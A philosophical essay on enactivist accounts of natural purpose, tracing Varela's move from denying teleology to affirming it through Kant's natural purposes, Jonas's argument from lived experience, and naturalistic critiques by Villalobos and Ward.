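# Enactivism on natural purposes: why organisms are said to have goals of their own and machines are not

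## Purpose in a system and purpose in an observer's description

Enactivism is an approach to life and mind which holds that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch launched it in 1991 with their book *The Embodied Mind*. Some writers now use the name for theories of perception that owe little to biology, but the enactivists who write about natural purposes start from the way a living cell produces and maintains itself. They conclude that organisms, down to single cells, literally have goals, which most modern biologists avoid saying. Some of these enactivists also argue that ordinary machines have only the goals people give them.

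Both conclusions depend on whether a goal exists in the system itself or only in a description of it. People say that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees and that a cell seeks food. Inside the thermostat, a switch closes when the room cools, the heater runs, and the switch opens once the room is warm. That account includes no aim, and a person chose the 20 degrees. Nobody set the cell to look for food, but a chemist could also describe its movements receptor by receptor without mentioning a goal.

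Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that makes the question harder to dismiss. A plant's roots change their direction of growth in response to water, and a teaspoon of salt dissolves in it. Both respond to water in a sense, but it seems natural to say that the water matters to the plant and very odd to say that it matters to the salt. The dispute is over whether that difference lies in the plant or in how people habitually talk about it.

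One view is that goals exist only in descriptions. Someone who has watched a system long enough to know where it tends to end up finds it convenient to call that end state an aim. The cybernetician Stafford Beer took this view in his preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), where he called purpose "a mental construct imported by the observer".

Biologists more often favour teleonomy, which treats talk of goals as shorthand for mechanism and natural selection. A heart is "for" pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and a biologist could in principle replace the shorthand with that history. Huffermann reads the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr as holding that talk of purpose is a convenience and that the proper explanation refers to measurable mechanisms. The shorthand here refers to something real, since the selection did happen,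 but it happened to a lineage and doesn't supply an aim that a particular animal has now.

The remaining answer is that purpose is a real feature of organisms. Its defenders call this intrinsic teleology, purposiveness that arises from a system's own organisation and belongs to the system itself. They contrast it with derived purpose, or extrinsic teleology, in which a goal is only given or attributed to a system by a designer, user or observer, like the thermostat's 20 degrees. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argued that all living things have intrinsic teleology. They built on Immanuel Kant's notion of a natural purpose, a thing whose parts produce one another and the whole. They also drew heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had argued since the early 1950s that even the simplest organism has a concern for its own continuation.

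What makes the paper more than another entry in an old debate is that Varela had started out on the other side.

### The cell that produces itself

Varela was born in Chile in 1946, took a doctorate in biology at Harvard and returned in 1970 to the University of Chile, where he worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana. The two wanted to know what all living things have in common. They thought the usual lists of properties, such as reproduction and evolution, overlooked something more basic, because a thing has to exist as a distinct unit before it can reproduce. Their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is autopoietic if its processes continually produce the components that make up those processes and mark the system off from its surroundings.

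The living cell is the standard example. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson describe how its metabolism and membrane depend on each other. The metabolic reactions need catalysts, and the membrane keeps those catalysts close together. Without it they would drift apart, and the reactions would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane, in turn, would not last without a steady supply of repair components, which the metabolism makes.

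Maturana and Varela compared the cell with a car and a crystal. A car has many interlocking processes, but none of them produces the car's parts. A factory makes those, and it operates independently of the car. Maturana and Varela used the term "allopoietic" for such machines, which produce something other than themselves. A crystal is defined by the spatial arrangement of its components. In a cell, that arrangement keeps changing as molecules come and go, but the pattern of production stays constant. Maturana and Varela thought that autopoiesis in physical space was both necessary and sufficient for life. Later enactivists mostly still consider it necessary but no longer sufficient, for reasons that bear directly on purpose.

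### The denial of purpose in the 1970s

None of this required a goal, and Maturana and Varela devoted a chapter to this point in their 1973 essay, which makes up the latter part of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. They described their approach as mechanistic, meaning that they would appeal to no force or principle outside physics. They also called living systems machines, a word that is now misleading. Thompson (2004) explains in *Life and mind* that they meant any system whose operation follows from the relations among its components and how physical parts realise those relations, rather than an artefact.

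Their argument against purpose starts from that definition. Describing a machine's organisation means stating how its components relate and the rules by which they interact and change. Given those rules and the right conditions, each state of the machine follows necessarily. A purpose is neither one of the relations nor one of the rules, so it plays no part in producing what the machine does. An observer introduces it by placing the machine in a wider setting, considering an earlier and a later state together, and explaining the earlier by the later. Maturana and Varela thought this was useful, but only for communication between people. Someone who learns that a machine is for washing clothes can already imagine a good part of how it must work. They concluded that "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems".

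An earlier essay by Maturana in the same volume illustrates the point with a parable. Two groups of workers each build a house. The first group has instructions that describe the house, so its members know what they are making. The second works from thirteen identical books that contain no description of a house, only a path of changing relationships to carry through. Both groups build a house, but in the second case only an onlooker knows that it is one. For Maturana, the genome and the nervous system are like those books. When an observer sees a finished organism or a successful piece of behaviour and reads it back into the process as a goal, the goal belongs to the observer's description, not to the process.

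This denial covers cars as well as cells, since on the 1970s view a car's purpose belongs to the people who make and drive it, not to its organisation. Purpose therefore could not distinguish organisms from machines. Maturana and Varela instead distinguished them by individuality. An autopoietic system, they wrote, determines through its own operation what belongs to it, regardless of who observes it, whereas the boundaries of an allopoietic machine depend on an observer who decides what to count as its inputs and outputs. Maturana and Varela thus already accepted at least one observer-independent fact about organisms that was not true of cars, and later enactivists tried to derive purpose from it.

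The argument against purpose shows only that the specification of a living system doesn't include purpose. Purpose could still be a consequence of what the specification does include. A list of the positions and velocities of molecules doesn't include temperature, for example, but few people conclude that temperature exists only in descriptions.

### Autonomy and precariousness

Autopoiesis, at least in the cell, concerns the production of molecules. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela generalised the idea to other kinds of network and called the wider class autonomous systems. Villalobos and Ward (2015) reproduce his definition in *Living Systems*. The processes in an autonomous system depend on one another for their generation and for their realisation as a network; they constitute the system as a unity in whatever domain they exist; and they determine how the system can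 interact with its environment. Varela saw this circular dependence in the nervous system and the immune system, and hinted that conversations might have it too. Autonomy in this sense depends on how a system is organised, and has little to do with the everyday sense in which a driverless vehicle is autonomous.

The circular dependence is called operational closure, and Di Paolo and Thompson give a procedure for finding it. A scientist interferes with one process and watches what happens to others. Turning the dial on a thermostat only changes the temperature at which the room settles, but unplugging the air conditioner stops the temperature regulation altogether, so Di Paolo and Thompson call the working air conditioner an enabling condition for it. The scientist draws an arrow from each process to every process that would stop without it. A group of processes is operationally closed if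 each member has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, but the sun does not need them, so the sun enables the network without being part of it.

Di Paolo and Thompson also answer the objection that their account still depends on the observer. They grant that the scientist chooses what to measure, and that someone who ignores the membrane will probably miss the loop in the cell. But if the loop exists, the choice of measurements did not create it, and it will last until some of its processes stop. Their argument is similar to the one Maturana and Varela made about individuality, but in a form that a laboratory could in principle apply.

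But closure alone is too easy to achieve. In a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that update according to their neighbours' states, the equilibrium of each unit can depend on the equilibrium of the others. These dependencies form a closed network, but nothing of interest for life or purpose follows. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness. Broadly, a precarious system would run down or fall apart without its own continuing activity. Their exact condition is that each process in the network stops or runs down without the enabling relations that the closed network provides. Perishability is not enough, since all material things eventually wear out. A process that would continue with outside support alone after the network had gone is not precarious in this sense, even if the network had previously helped to sustain it.

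Current enactivists define autonomy as operational closure together with precariousness, which is stricter than Varela's formal definition of 1979. Precariousness means that each process in the cell tends to stop unless the others keep it going. The system therefore has to take in energy and matter and keep working just to "buy time", as Di Paolo and Thompson put it, against the tendencies of its own parts.

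If a system would cease to exist without its own activity, it seems that the activity can go well or badly for the system itself, even if nobody ever observes it. Di Paolo adds the notion of adaptivity, a capacity to detect a drift towards breakdown and act against it, which is meant to turn this dependence into something more like pursuing a goal. According to Huffermann, the goal of staying in existence is "in the eye of the beholder" for the classical theory of autopoiesis, while for enactivists there is good reason to ascribe it to the systems themselves. Maturana never ascribed this goal to the systems themselves, and Villalobos and Ward think he was right not to, at least on the basis of operational closure alone.

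### A claim about organisms and a claim about machines

This work has led enactivists to claim that organisms have intrinsic teleology, meaning that their goals are their own, because they maintain themselves under constant threat of breakdown. They also claim that a machine that doesn't maintain itself in this precarious way has only derived purposes, however purposeful it may look.

According to an early version of the claim, machines lack goals of their own because they are controlled from outside. Villalobos and Ward quote Thompson's 2007 book *Mind in Life*, where he writes that a living cell or an ant colony determines its own behaviour, whereas human designers determine and control an automatic bank machine from outside. They counter with a remark of Maturana's about push-button machines. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers it but does not instruct it, because what happens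 next depends on how the recorder is built. In that sense every physical system determines its own behaviour, so self-determination does not distinguish the cell or the colony from the bank machine.

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, give a better version of the argument, based on where a system's identity comes from. If a designer has fully specified what a system is, and the system cannot regenerate its own constitution by its own actions, then they think it can only follow the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". It may learn, but at some level somebody else will have limited how it can change. Maturana's tape recorder does not count against this, since it did not build itself and cannot repair itself. Still, the argument needs the premise that a system has goals of its own only if it makes its own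 constitution. A critic could reasonably reject that premise, since it is more or less the point in dispute.

The claim about machines does not follow from the claim about organisms. Precarious self-maintenance could be sufficient for having goals, as the claim about organisms holds, without being necessary, as the claim about machines requires. Even if bacteria have goals because they keep themselves going, something else might give another system goals of its own.

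Huffermann argues that minimal life brings agency with it, but that an agent need not, in principle, be a biological individual, since other self-organising systems could meet the same conditions. This is a natural view for anyone who accepts Varela's 1979 generalisation. It relaxes the demand that an agent be alive but keeps the demand that it sustain itself. The claim about machines likewise allows that a machine could have purposes of its own, but only if it maintained itself precariously.

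Someone who held Maturana and Varela's view from the 1970s could accept that a thermostat's purpose comes from the people who use it, but would say much the same of the purpose people see in a cell. The contrast between organisms and machines would then have nothing to do with purpose. To keep purpose as part of the contrast, an enactivist first needs the claim that organisms have goals of their own, and then a separate argument that only precarious self-maintenance can give a system such goals.

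## Kant's tree: how Varela came to accept purposes in nature

Weber and Varela drew much of their claim that organisms have purposes of their own from Kant. In 1790, Kant described organisms as natural purposes but denied that anyone could know that purposes were really at work in them. Weber and Varela try to keep his description and remove this limit on what can be known.

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant first set aside purposes that consist only in one thing's usefulness to another. Pine trees grow well in the wide tracts of sand that the sea once left in the north, but nobody can conclude that the sea left the sand for the sake of the pines. Reindeer and driftwood help people survive in the Arctic, but Kant saw no reason why people had to live there. Their usefulness would reveal a purpose in nature only if the existence of the people were itself a purpose, which he thought no study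 of nature could establish. So he looked for things that seem purposive when considered on their own.

### What a tree does and a watch does not

Kant provisionally defined a natural purpose as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree fits this definition in three ways. First, it produces its species, since it generates another tree of the same kind, just as an earlier tree generated it. Second, it produces itself as an individual by growing. Kant thought growth was quite different from a mere increase in size, because the tree separates and recombines the raw material it takes in and turns it into a substance of its own kind. Third, its parts maintain one another. The tree makes its leaves, but it dies if it repeatedly loses them. A bud grafted onto another tree grows into a plant of the bud's own kind, so Kant suggested that we could regard every twig as a separate tree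 living on its host.

Kant considered this definition inexact and replaced it with two criteria. The difficulty was that causes normally run in one direction, so an effect can't produce its own cause. He found an exception in human planning. A house brings in rent, but the thought of that rent also caused someone to build the house. Here an effect can act as a cause only because somebody had an idea of it beforehand.

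A natural purpose must meet two criteria. First, its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, which is also true of anything a craftsman makes to a plan. Second, the parts must form a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form, without an outside maker whose idea produces the whole.

A watch meets the design criterion. Each wheel has its shape and place because of what the whole watch has to do, and one wheel is there to move another. But the watch fails the criterion of mutual production, because its wheels do not produce one another. The watchmaker produced them all, guided by an idea of the watch. A watch also does not make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself. Kant concluded that a machine has only the power to move, while an organised being has a "formative power" which it passes on to the materials it takes in.

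Weber and Varela say that Kant anticipated the definition of autopoiesis almost literally. This is fair as far as mutual production goes. But autopoiesis requires a boundary, which Kant's criteria do not include, and reproduction, which Kant listed first among the things a tree does, is not part of autopoiesis.

### Why Kant did not claim to know that organisms have purposes

Up to this point, Kant's view resembles enactivism. But he added that the concept of a natural purpose is "regulative" and not "constitutive", meaning that we can use it to guide our investigation of organisms but not to establish what they are. Anatomists, for example, assume that every part of an animal has a purpose and then look for it. Kant thought they could no more give up this assumption than physicists could give up the assumption that nothing happens by chance. He still considered it a rule for studying animals,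 not evidence that a purpose had produced them.

The rule belongs to what Kant called judgement, the faculty "for thinking the particular under the universal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). Sometimes we have a general law and only need to apply it. With an organism, we have the particular thing and must search for a principle to make sense of it. Kant called this reflective judgement.

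Kant's reason for the restriction is the way human beings understand things. We explain a whole by starting with its parts and working out what they produce together. In an organism the parts also seem to depend on the whole, and we can make sense of this only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first and guided the production of the parts. Kant used "purpose" to mean an effect that comes about through an idea of that effect. But he could conceive, without contradiction, of a different kind of understanding that grasps the whole at once, sees directly how the parts follow from it, and so has no need to think of purposes. He wrote that an understanding higher than ours might even find that mechanism alone makes organisms possible.

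Kant therefore called the principle "only subjectively valid for us", but he thought we could not do without it. He wrote that no human reason could hope to understand from mechanical causes alone how nature produces "even a blade of grass".

Many later readers took Kant to mean that organisms are really mechanisms and that talk of purpose is a convenient fiction. Weber and Varela object to this reading, which they connect with teleonomy, and Kant's text supports them. Kant did not claim to know that organisms are really mechanisms, and he did not expect a mechanical explanation ever to replace the purposive one. He thought we cannot understand organisms without the idea of purpose, even though we cannot know that purposes exist in them, whereas Maturana and Varela in the 1970s thought biologists could do without it.

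### Varela's change of mind

In the chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, Maturana and Varela (1980) concluded that teleology and teleonomy are "unnecessary for the understanding of the living organization" and described living systems as "purposeless". But in 2002, Weber and Varela wrote that self-production "shows the organism as involved in the fundamental purpose of maintaining its identity".

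The texts in between show how much of the later view Varela held before he accepted its conclusion. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) he still used "machine" and "system" interchangeably. Thompson quotes a footnote in which Varela grants that the two words have different connotations but calls the differences inessential for what he is doing. Kant, by contrast, had considered the difference between an organism and a machine very important.

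In *The Creative Circle*, Varela contrasted a dog with a car. If his car failed to start one morning, he would be tempted to think it was angry with him, but he knew that people had designed it. Nobody designed the dog, he wrote, and it does not seem to be there for any purpose we could easily agree on. This denies the dog only a derived purpose, one that comes from someone else. The dog may still have aims of its own, as Kant's natural purposes appear to.

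In a 1991 essay that Weber and Varela quote at length, Varela said that sugar has no significance as food until a bacterium uses it to keep itself going. He already held that an organism gives significance to its surroundings, but according to Thompson he still resisted calling this teleology. Thompson finds the same resistance in *Patterns of Life*, where Varela (1997) said that biologists can understand living things only if they put the autonomy of organisms at the centre. Varela wrote that essay for a conference in 1992, so it isn't evidence of what he thought in the later 1990s.

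Thompson quotes from a set of emails that are the evidence for that period. In June 1999 he told Varela that the old position on purposes seemed inconsistent with Varela's commitment to phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of teleology. He preferred to speak of sense-making, an organism's evaluation of what it meets as good or bad for its own continuation, and said that whether this amounted to teleology was "another matter". Thompson did not accept the distinction because he thought sense-making was itself teleological. When Thompson pressed the point again in December, Varela answered that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", one that is "intrinsic to life in action" and needs no source outside it.

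I think Thompson was right about the dependence.

An organism can evaluate something as good for its continuation only if its continuation already counts as good in some way. Sense-making therefore depends on purpose. This can be used to argue that organisms have purposes because they make sense of things, but someone who remains suspicious of purposes in nature can instead conclude that bacteria do not literally make sense of anything.

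Varela died on 28 May 2001 (Thompson 2007, *Mind in Life*), and his paper with Weber came out the following year. Thompson found it strange that the paper does not mention Varela's earlier, opposite view. He thinks Varela changed his mind after immersing himself in phenomenology and in biological traditions influenced by Kant. He also says that Varela had earlier opposed teleonomy, whereas the later paper defends Kant's natural purposes. This understates the change, because Maturana and Varela had targeted teleology as well as teleonomy and called living systems purposeless without qualification. Thompson, who was Varela's friend, also wonders whether Varela's long illness played a part, but this is a guess and does not affect whether the argument is sound.

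Thompson seems to have accepted purposes in organisms before Varela did. In his 2004 tribute, he tried to reconcile the two positions. He proposed that the argument of the 1970s was right to exclude purpose from the autopoietic organisation, and that purpose emerges when an actual organism interacts with its surroundings, because sense-making occurs in that interaction. The proposal works well for the evaluation of sugar but less well for the purpose of maintaining one's identity, which Weber and Varela derived from self-production itself.

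Thompson began *Mind in Life* with Varela in 1994 and finished it alone. Clarke, in *Autopoiesis and the Complexity of Life*, cites the book for Varela's move from denying teleology to affirming it. According to Ondřej Švec's *Handout* on the book's chapter about organisms, Thompson thinks Kant's restriction no longer holds, because biologists have mapped the molecular system inside the cell in detail and mathematicians can describe systems with circular causation. In his view, autopoiesis explains what a natural purpose is, and he contrasts this with the 1980 account of systems as purposeless. He kept this view in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), where he describes living beings as sense-making beings that bring forth significance.

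Maturana did not follow them. In his foreword to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* he had already referred readers to the 1979 book for Varela's independent views on their joint essay. Autopoiesis alone was evidently not enough to make its inventors accept purposes, since one never did and the other took more than 25 years to do so.

### The argument of 2002

Weber and Varela start from the claim that self-production creates an individual. A cell sets itself apart from its surroundings by its own activity. They argue for this from biology, and it is the best supported part of the paper. But it is hard to extend to Kant's example of a tree. They say a multicellular organism is not an autopoietic unit in its own right but inherits its autonomy "through the configuration of its neural identity", and a tree has no neurons. Its cells are individuals on this account, but it is unclear what makes the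 whole tree an individual.

They then write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", and that the organism's basic purpose is to maintain its identity. This is the decisive step, and they mostly assert it. In support, they point to precariousness, which shows that the organism will cease to exist if its activity stops, but not that the organism acts in order to go on existing, or that ceasing to exist would be a failure and not just an end.

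They also grant that someone can study the circle of metabolism and membrane "entirely from the outside", as most biochemists do, but they claim that self-construction creates a point of view at the same time. If so, a complete biochemical description would leave out that point of view, and they need other evidence for it. They find it in Jonas's appeal to our own experience of wanting to live.

Weber and Varela then argue, with good reason, that no individual of this kind can be self-contained, because metabolism needs matter and energy from outside. They infer that the organism has a further purpose, to give its surroundings meaning. What happens around it matters only insofar as it affects its self-maintenance, so everything that affects the organism acquires a value, as something to approach or avoid. This follows reasonably well if the organism really has the purpose of maintaining itself,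 but there is still a gap, because a substance can be bad for a cell without the cell registering this at all. Di Paolo later introduced adaptivity to deal with this problem.

In the same pages they say that a self-produced individual is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency", and that life is always subjective "in the strong sense of the word". They give no separate argument for sensation. Thompson accepts most of the reasoning but did not go that far. He saw no reason to think that a single cell has any access to its own sense-making, and he thought subjective experience probably requires a nervous system.

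### Does a science of self-organisation answer Kant?

Weber and Varela point out that, unlike Kant, they no longer have to speculate about self-organisation in nature. Cell biology describes how an organism's parts produce one another in far greater detail than Kant could. But Kant never doubted that this happened, and he treated growth, grafting and the death of a stripped tree as plain facts. His doubts were about whether this mutual production implies a purpose in nature.

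Better science could even weaken the case for real purposes in nature. Kant thought we need the idea of purpose because we can't explain organisms in purely mechanical terms. If biologists can now explain how the parts of a cell produce one another, we may no longer need the idea, which was roughly Varela's position in the 1970s. If they can't, Kant's restriction still applies, and we can use the idea to think about organisms but can't claim to know that they really have purposes.

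Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, follow the Kant scholar Peter McLaughlin in taking "mechanical" explanation to mean that the parts determine the whole and never the reverse. On this reading, Weber and Varela can reply that research on self-organisation is not mechanical in Kant's sense, because it explains physically how a whole also shapes its parts. This removes one of Kant's premises, that we can understand such dependence only by supposing a prior idea of the whole. But the reply replaces that idea with circular causation, and showing that circular causation is purposive takes a further argument.

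Weber and Varela's treatment of Kant's higher understanding does not supply that argument. They conclude that our perspective as living beings is "nothing less than" this understanding in embodied form, so that we can grasp the purposes of organisms directly. But in Kant's text, the higher understanding could do without purposes, so we would have less reason to believe in them if we had it.

The authors are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They say they can go beyond Kant only by combining two developments, the science of self-organisation and the study of the living body as we experience it. They add that teleology is objective "not in an absolute sense", but only in so far as an organism is a centre that organises matter. By their own account, then, the science alone does not turn Kant's rule for judgement into a fact about nature.

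### Explaining purpose or starting from it

Other biologists and philosophers have tried to account for natural purposes through science alone. Their organisational approach distinguishes two kinds of causal factor in an organism. Processes are flows and transformations of matter and energy. Constraints are structures that channel those processes while staying relatively stable themselves, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction or blood vessels channel the blood. When the constraints depend on one another for their continued existence, the system has "closure of constraints". Gambarotto and Mossio use this criterion to exclude the water cycle, which is circular but continues only because of outside conditions. An artefact may exist because of what it does, but, unlike an organism, only because a person wants that effect and makes the artefact.

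*With Kant, Beyond Kant* (2025) defends this approach but asks whether Weber and Varela's appeal to scientific progress is enough. It argues that a successor to Kant has to change two of his assumptions. The first concerns causation. Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, the paper allows one component to play several causal roles. The heart, for example, is an efficient cause of the lungs' continued existence because it helps to maintain them. The lungs also maintain the heart, so each organ's work helps to explain why the other is still there. The paper counts this as final causation, or causation by a goal.

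The other change drops the design criterion and keeps only mutual production. Kant needed an idea of the whole to say what the parts were supposed to do. On the organisational approach, the requirements come from the parts themselves, because each can work only if the others do. The system's goal is then the set of conditions for its existence that it helps to bring about. This goal can change. A tadpole maintains itself even as it loses its gills and tail and becomes a frog. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* treats self-maintenance as an unbroken succession of organisations, each of which keeps itself going and helps to produce the next.

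This argument is more careful than the one from 2002, and it does not rely on anyone's experience of being alive. But the approach has a similar gap. Its defenders say that an organism should behave in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist". It is a fact that the organism would cease to exist, but the "should" follows only if continued existence is already a goal. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* quotes a founding statement of the approach that says the conditions of existence "can be interpreted as the goal". A follower of Kant could agree with that statement, since Kant thought we were bound to interpret organisms in this way. The paper also refers readers to a critique of this argument by the philosopher Luca Corti.

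Gambarotto and Mossio think that enactivists are not really trying to solve Kant's problem. They trace the organisational approach to Kant because that approach tries to explain how parts can form a purposive whole. They argue that enactivism has more in common with G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosopher of the next generation, who praised Kant's distinction between internal and external purposes but rejected his insistence on mechanical explanation. Hegel noted that a severed finger decomposes and is no longer a finger, and concluded that one can't understand an organism by taking it apart. He assumed that organisms are purposive and used this to explain what they do, including how they come to have minds, but he did not explain how their parts give rise to purposes. According to Gambarotto and Mossio, enactivists do much the same, although they cite Kant and never mention Hegel.

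This is convincing as an account of enactivist research, and the two authors allow for exceptions, such as Di Paolo's work on adaptivity. They class the original theory of autopoiesis with the Kantian route, so on their account Varela moved from one route to the other. The account fits the 2002 paper less well, because Weber and Varela claim to have resolved the difficulty that Kant left open. If the Hegelian reading is right, they assumed that organisms are purposive and showed how much one can do with that assumption.

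A scientist may reasonably assume that organisms are purposive if the assumption leads to good research, but enactivists need a further reason to deny that a machine could be purposive too. The organisational approach at least provides a condition that an engineer could test for, and a machine whose constraints maintained one another would meet it.

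## Jonas's divine mathematician: can purpose be seen from outside?

Weber and Varela took their evidence that an organism has a point of view from Hans Jonas, who thought that no description from outside could reveal one. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas imagined a bodiless God who is a perfect mathematician. This God knows every law of physics and follows the motion of every particle. Jonas asked whether such a God could tell that some of the matter was alive.

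Jonas thought purpose could not be seen from outside. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, quotes the passage in which Jonas describes what the divine mathematician would find. Physics would account for every event in the organism, just as it does in a rock. An animal seems to remain the same individual while matter passes through it, but the mathematician would find only a place where many physical processes happen to cross. It would see a pattern in moving matter, like a ripple in a stream, and no striving.

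Jonas concluded that the mathematician had missed something real. He wrote that "we happen to have inside knowledge" because we are living bodies ourselves, so we know from our own case that a system of matter can exist for its own sake and keep itself going. Jonas called the appearance of such systems an "ontological surprise", a new kind of being that nobody could have predicted from physics.

Jonas meant the mathematician to miss both the individual organism and its concern for itself, but he probably underrated what the mathematician could learn about the individual. An intellect that knows all the laws can calculate what would happen if a membrane burst or a reaction stopped. It could therefore carry out Di Paolo and Thompson's test for operational closure and find that certain processes in a cell depend on one another in a loop. It might never think to look for such loops, but it knows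 enough to find them. It is much less clear how it could calculate that the cell has any concern for whether the loop continues.

### The argument from one's own case

Jonas's case for this concern has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each of us knows at first hand a concern to go on living.
2. We are material organisms, so this concern belongs to a material thing.
3. Other organisms share the organisation that grounds the concern in us.
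4. So purpose is a real feature of those organisms too.

The first two premises are strong. If a person wants to go on living, and the person is a material organism, then purpose exists somewhere in nature. A physicalist could say that the mathematician's description already contains the wish, because the wish consists in some pattern of brain activity. But even then, physics doesn't rule out purpose, and the mathematician has merely failed to recognise it.

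The third premise is much weaker, because people know by introspection that they want to live, but not which feature of their bodies gives rise to the wish. Jonas thought it was metabolism. A neuroscientist might say it was the brain, and every creature that has reported such a wish had a brain. Under deep anaesthesia a patient's metabolism continues, but the felt concern apparently stops. Jonas could answer that concern need not be felt, but he would then need evidence other than experience, which reveals only felt concern. Either way, the third premise has to come from biology, which studies organisms from the outside.

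### "Life can only be known by life"

Jonas summed up his method as "life can only be known by life". As Sachs explains it, we can correctly recognise a lion, a starfish or a maple tree as a fellow living thing only because we have experienced being alive ourselves. The bodiless mathematician has no such experience.

Weber and Varela use this idea to go beyond Kant, who held that we must think of organisms as purposive but cannot know that they are. For most of his life Kant attributed this necessity to the structure of human reason, whereas Weber and Varela, following Jonas, attribute it to our being alive. They argue that people are living beings before they are scientists, and that their own wish to go on existing is evidence of purpose. This lets them understand what another creature is doing when it struggles to survive, even a bacterium swimming away from a repellent chemical. Weber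 and Varela find a similar thought in Kant's last, unfinished notes, where he says that we know the forces of matter by acting on other bodies with our own.

But Kant's doubts were about the body's production of itself, not about whether human beings have purposes. A person's wish to live does not settle those doubts, because the bodily process can continue without the wish. Someone who wants to die still heals after a cut. Weber and Varela treat the wish as an expression of the body's self-maintenance, and they may be right, but having the wish does not show that they are.

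They also argue that we can't deny our own purposiveness without denying that we are sentient beings with a right to pursue an undisturbed life. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says there are no purposes anywhere, but it doesn't answer a biologist who denies purposes only to bacteria, because she can still accept that she has purposes herself.

"Life can only be known by life" may be true of how we acquire a concept but not of what justifies us in applying it. Jonas held that we first learn what a cause is from the effort of pushing against things that resist us. Even if he was right, physicists now apply the idea of force to colliding stones without supposing that the stones make an effort. Similarly, a biologist could learn what need is from being hungry, and then say that a bacterium needs sugar, meaning only that it will die without it.

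### Why Jonas stopped at metabolism

An argument from our own case might prove more than Jonas wanted. People consist of atoms as well as cells, and the first cells arose from chemistry that was not alive. If likeness to us is evidence of concern, it isn't obvious why atoms should have none.

Jonas's answer was that atoms have no metabolism. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, he says that all living beings have metabolism and no nonliving beings do. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism stays the same organism by continually exchanging it. Jonas wrote that an organism that became identical with a fixed collection of matter would have ceased to live. An organism's form is therefore partly independent of its matter at any moment, and Jonas called this freedom. The freedom is "needful" because the organism has to keep obtaining new matter or die.

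A stable atom has neither the freedom nor the need. It does not have to do anything to go on existing, so nothing it does can succeed or fail at preserving it. Jonas thought the distinction between form and matter was merely abstract for lifeless things and real only in organisms.

This is a clear reason for stopping at metabolism. It also suited Jonas because, according to *Life at the Margins of Matter* (2026), a central aim of his philosophical biology was to restore the distinction between organic and inorganic matter. But the mathematician could follow the exchange of matter in complete detail. Only the claim that concern comes with it depends on inside knowledge, and nobody knows from the inside at what point concern first appears. Di Paolo, whose account of adaptivity draws on Jonas, admitted that the choice of metabolism rests partly on intuition from outside science.

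Weber and Varela weaken the boundary by describing teleology as "a primordial tendency of matter" that shows itself in organisms. Such a tendency would presumably have existed in some form before organisms did.

### The case for describing organisms without goals

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward (2015) object to this whole way of thinking about organisms and contrast two attitudes to life. People with the "existentialist" attitude start from their own experience of choosing, valuing and pursuing goals, and ask why other living beings should lack what they find in themselves. People with the "naturalistic" attitude study life as they would any other natural phenomenon, and scientists do not explain rivers or lightning in terms of desires, choices or values. Villalobos had already defended a strict form of the naturalistic attitude in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins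 of Mind* (2014). He accepts that organisms are unusually complex but denies that they differ in kind from rivers or stars.

In their 2015 paper, Villalobos and Ward ask whether the circular organisation of living systems could justify the existentialist attitude without appeal to experience. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Enactivists and Maturana agree that this loop has no natural start or end. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a drawn circle, which, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. The surroundings are one stretch of the loop, between the animal's muscles and its sense organs, and nothing about the loop makes that stretch the target of the rest. Observers happen to stand there, so they naturally see the animal as directed towards it. Similarly, a moving object is approaching or receding only relative to a chosen point.

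Enactivists also appeal to the fact that organisms interact selectively with their surroundings, so that some things matter to them and others don't. Villalobos and Ward reply that selectivity is everywhere. A candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, but nobody concludes that it values oxygen. Similarly, the water in Villalobos's mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag, and Ward's weight changes the shape of his chair while the colour of his hair doesn't. Circularity and selectivity might still produce purpose in combination, but Villalobos and Ward think enactivists need to explain how, since neither is enough alone.

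This is a good argument against deriving purpose from the loop of sensing and moving, as Thompson did in the passages they examine. It is less effective against deriving it from precariousness, which they do not discuss. A loop without a starting point can still stop, and Jonas was concerned with the difference between continuing and stopping. Dependence is also not always mutual. A plant depends on the sun but the sun does not depend on the plant, wherever the observer stands. These facts don't show that the plant has a purpose, but they do show that the contrast between an organism and its surroundings isn't just a matter of the observer's position.

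Villalobos and Ward leave open whether something else could justify the existentialist attitude. The obvious candidate is lived experience, which they discuss in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016). There they call the step from human experience to the experience of all living organisms the "Jonasian inference". Jonas credited every organism with an early form of concern for its own preservation and of desire for what is good for it. Villalobos and Ward object that this is anthropomorphic because it attributes structures of human experience to amoebas. They add that Jonas himself thought his project rested on an anthropomorphic assumption, one that conflicts with the basic scientific rule against unexplained natural purposes.

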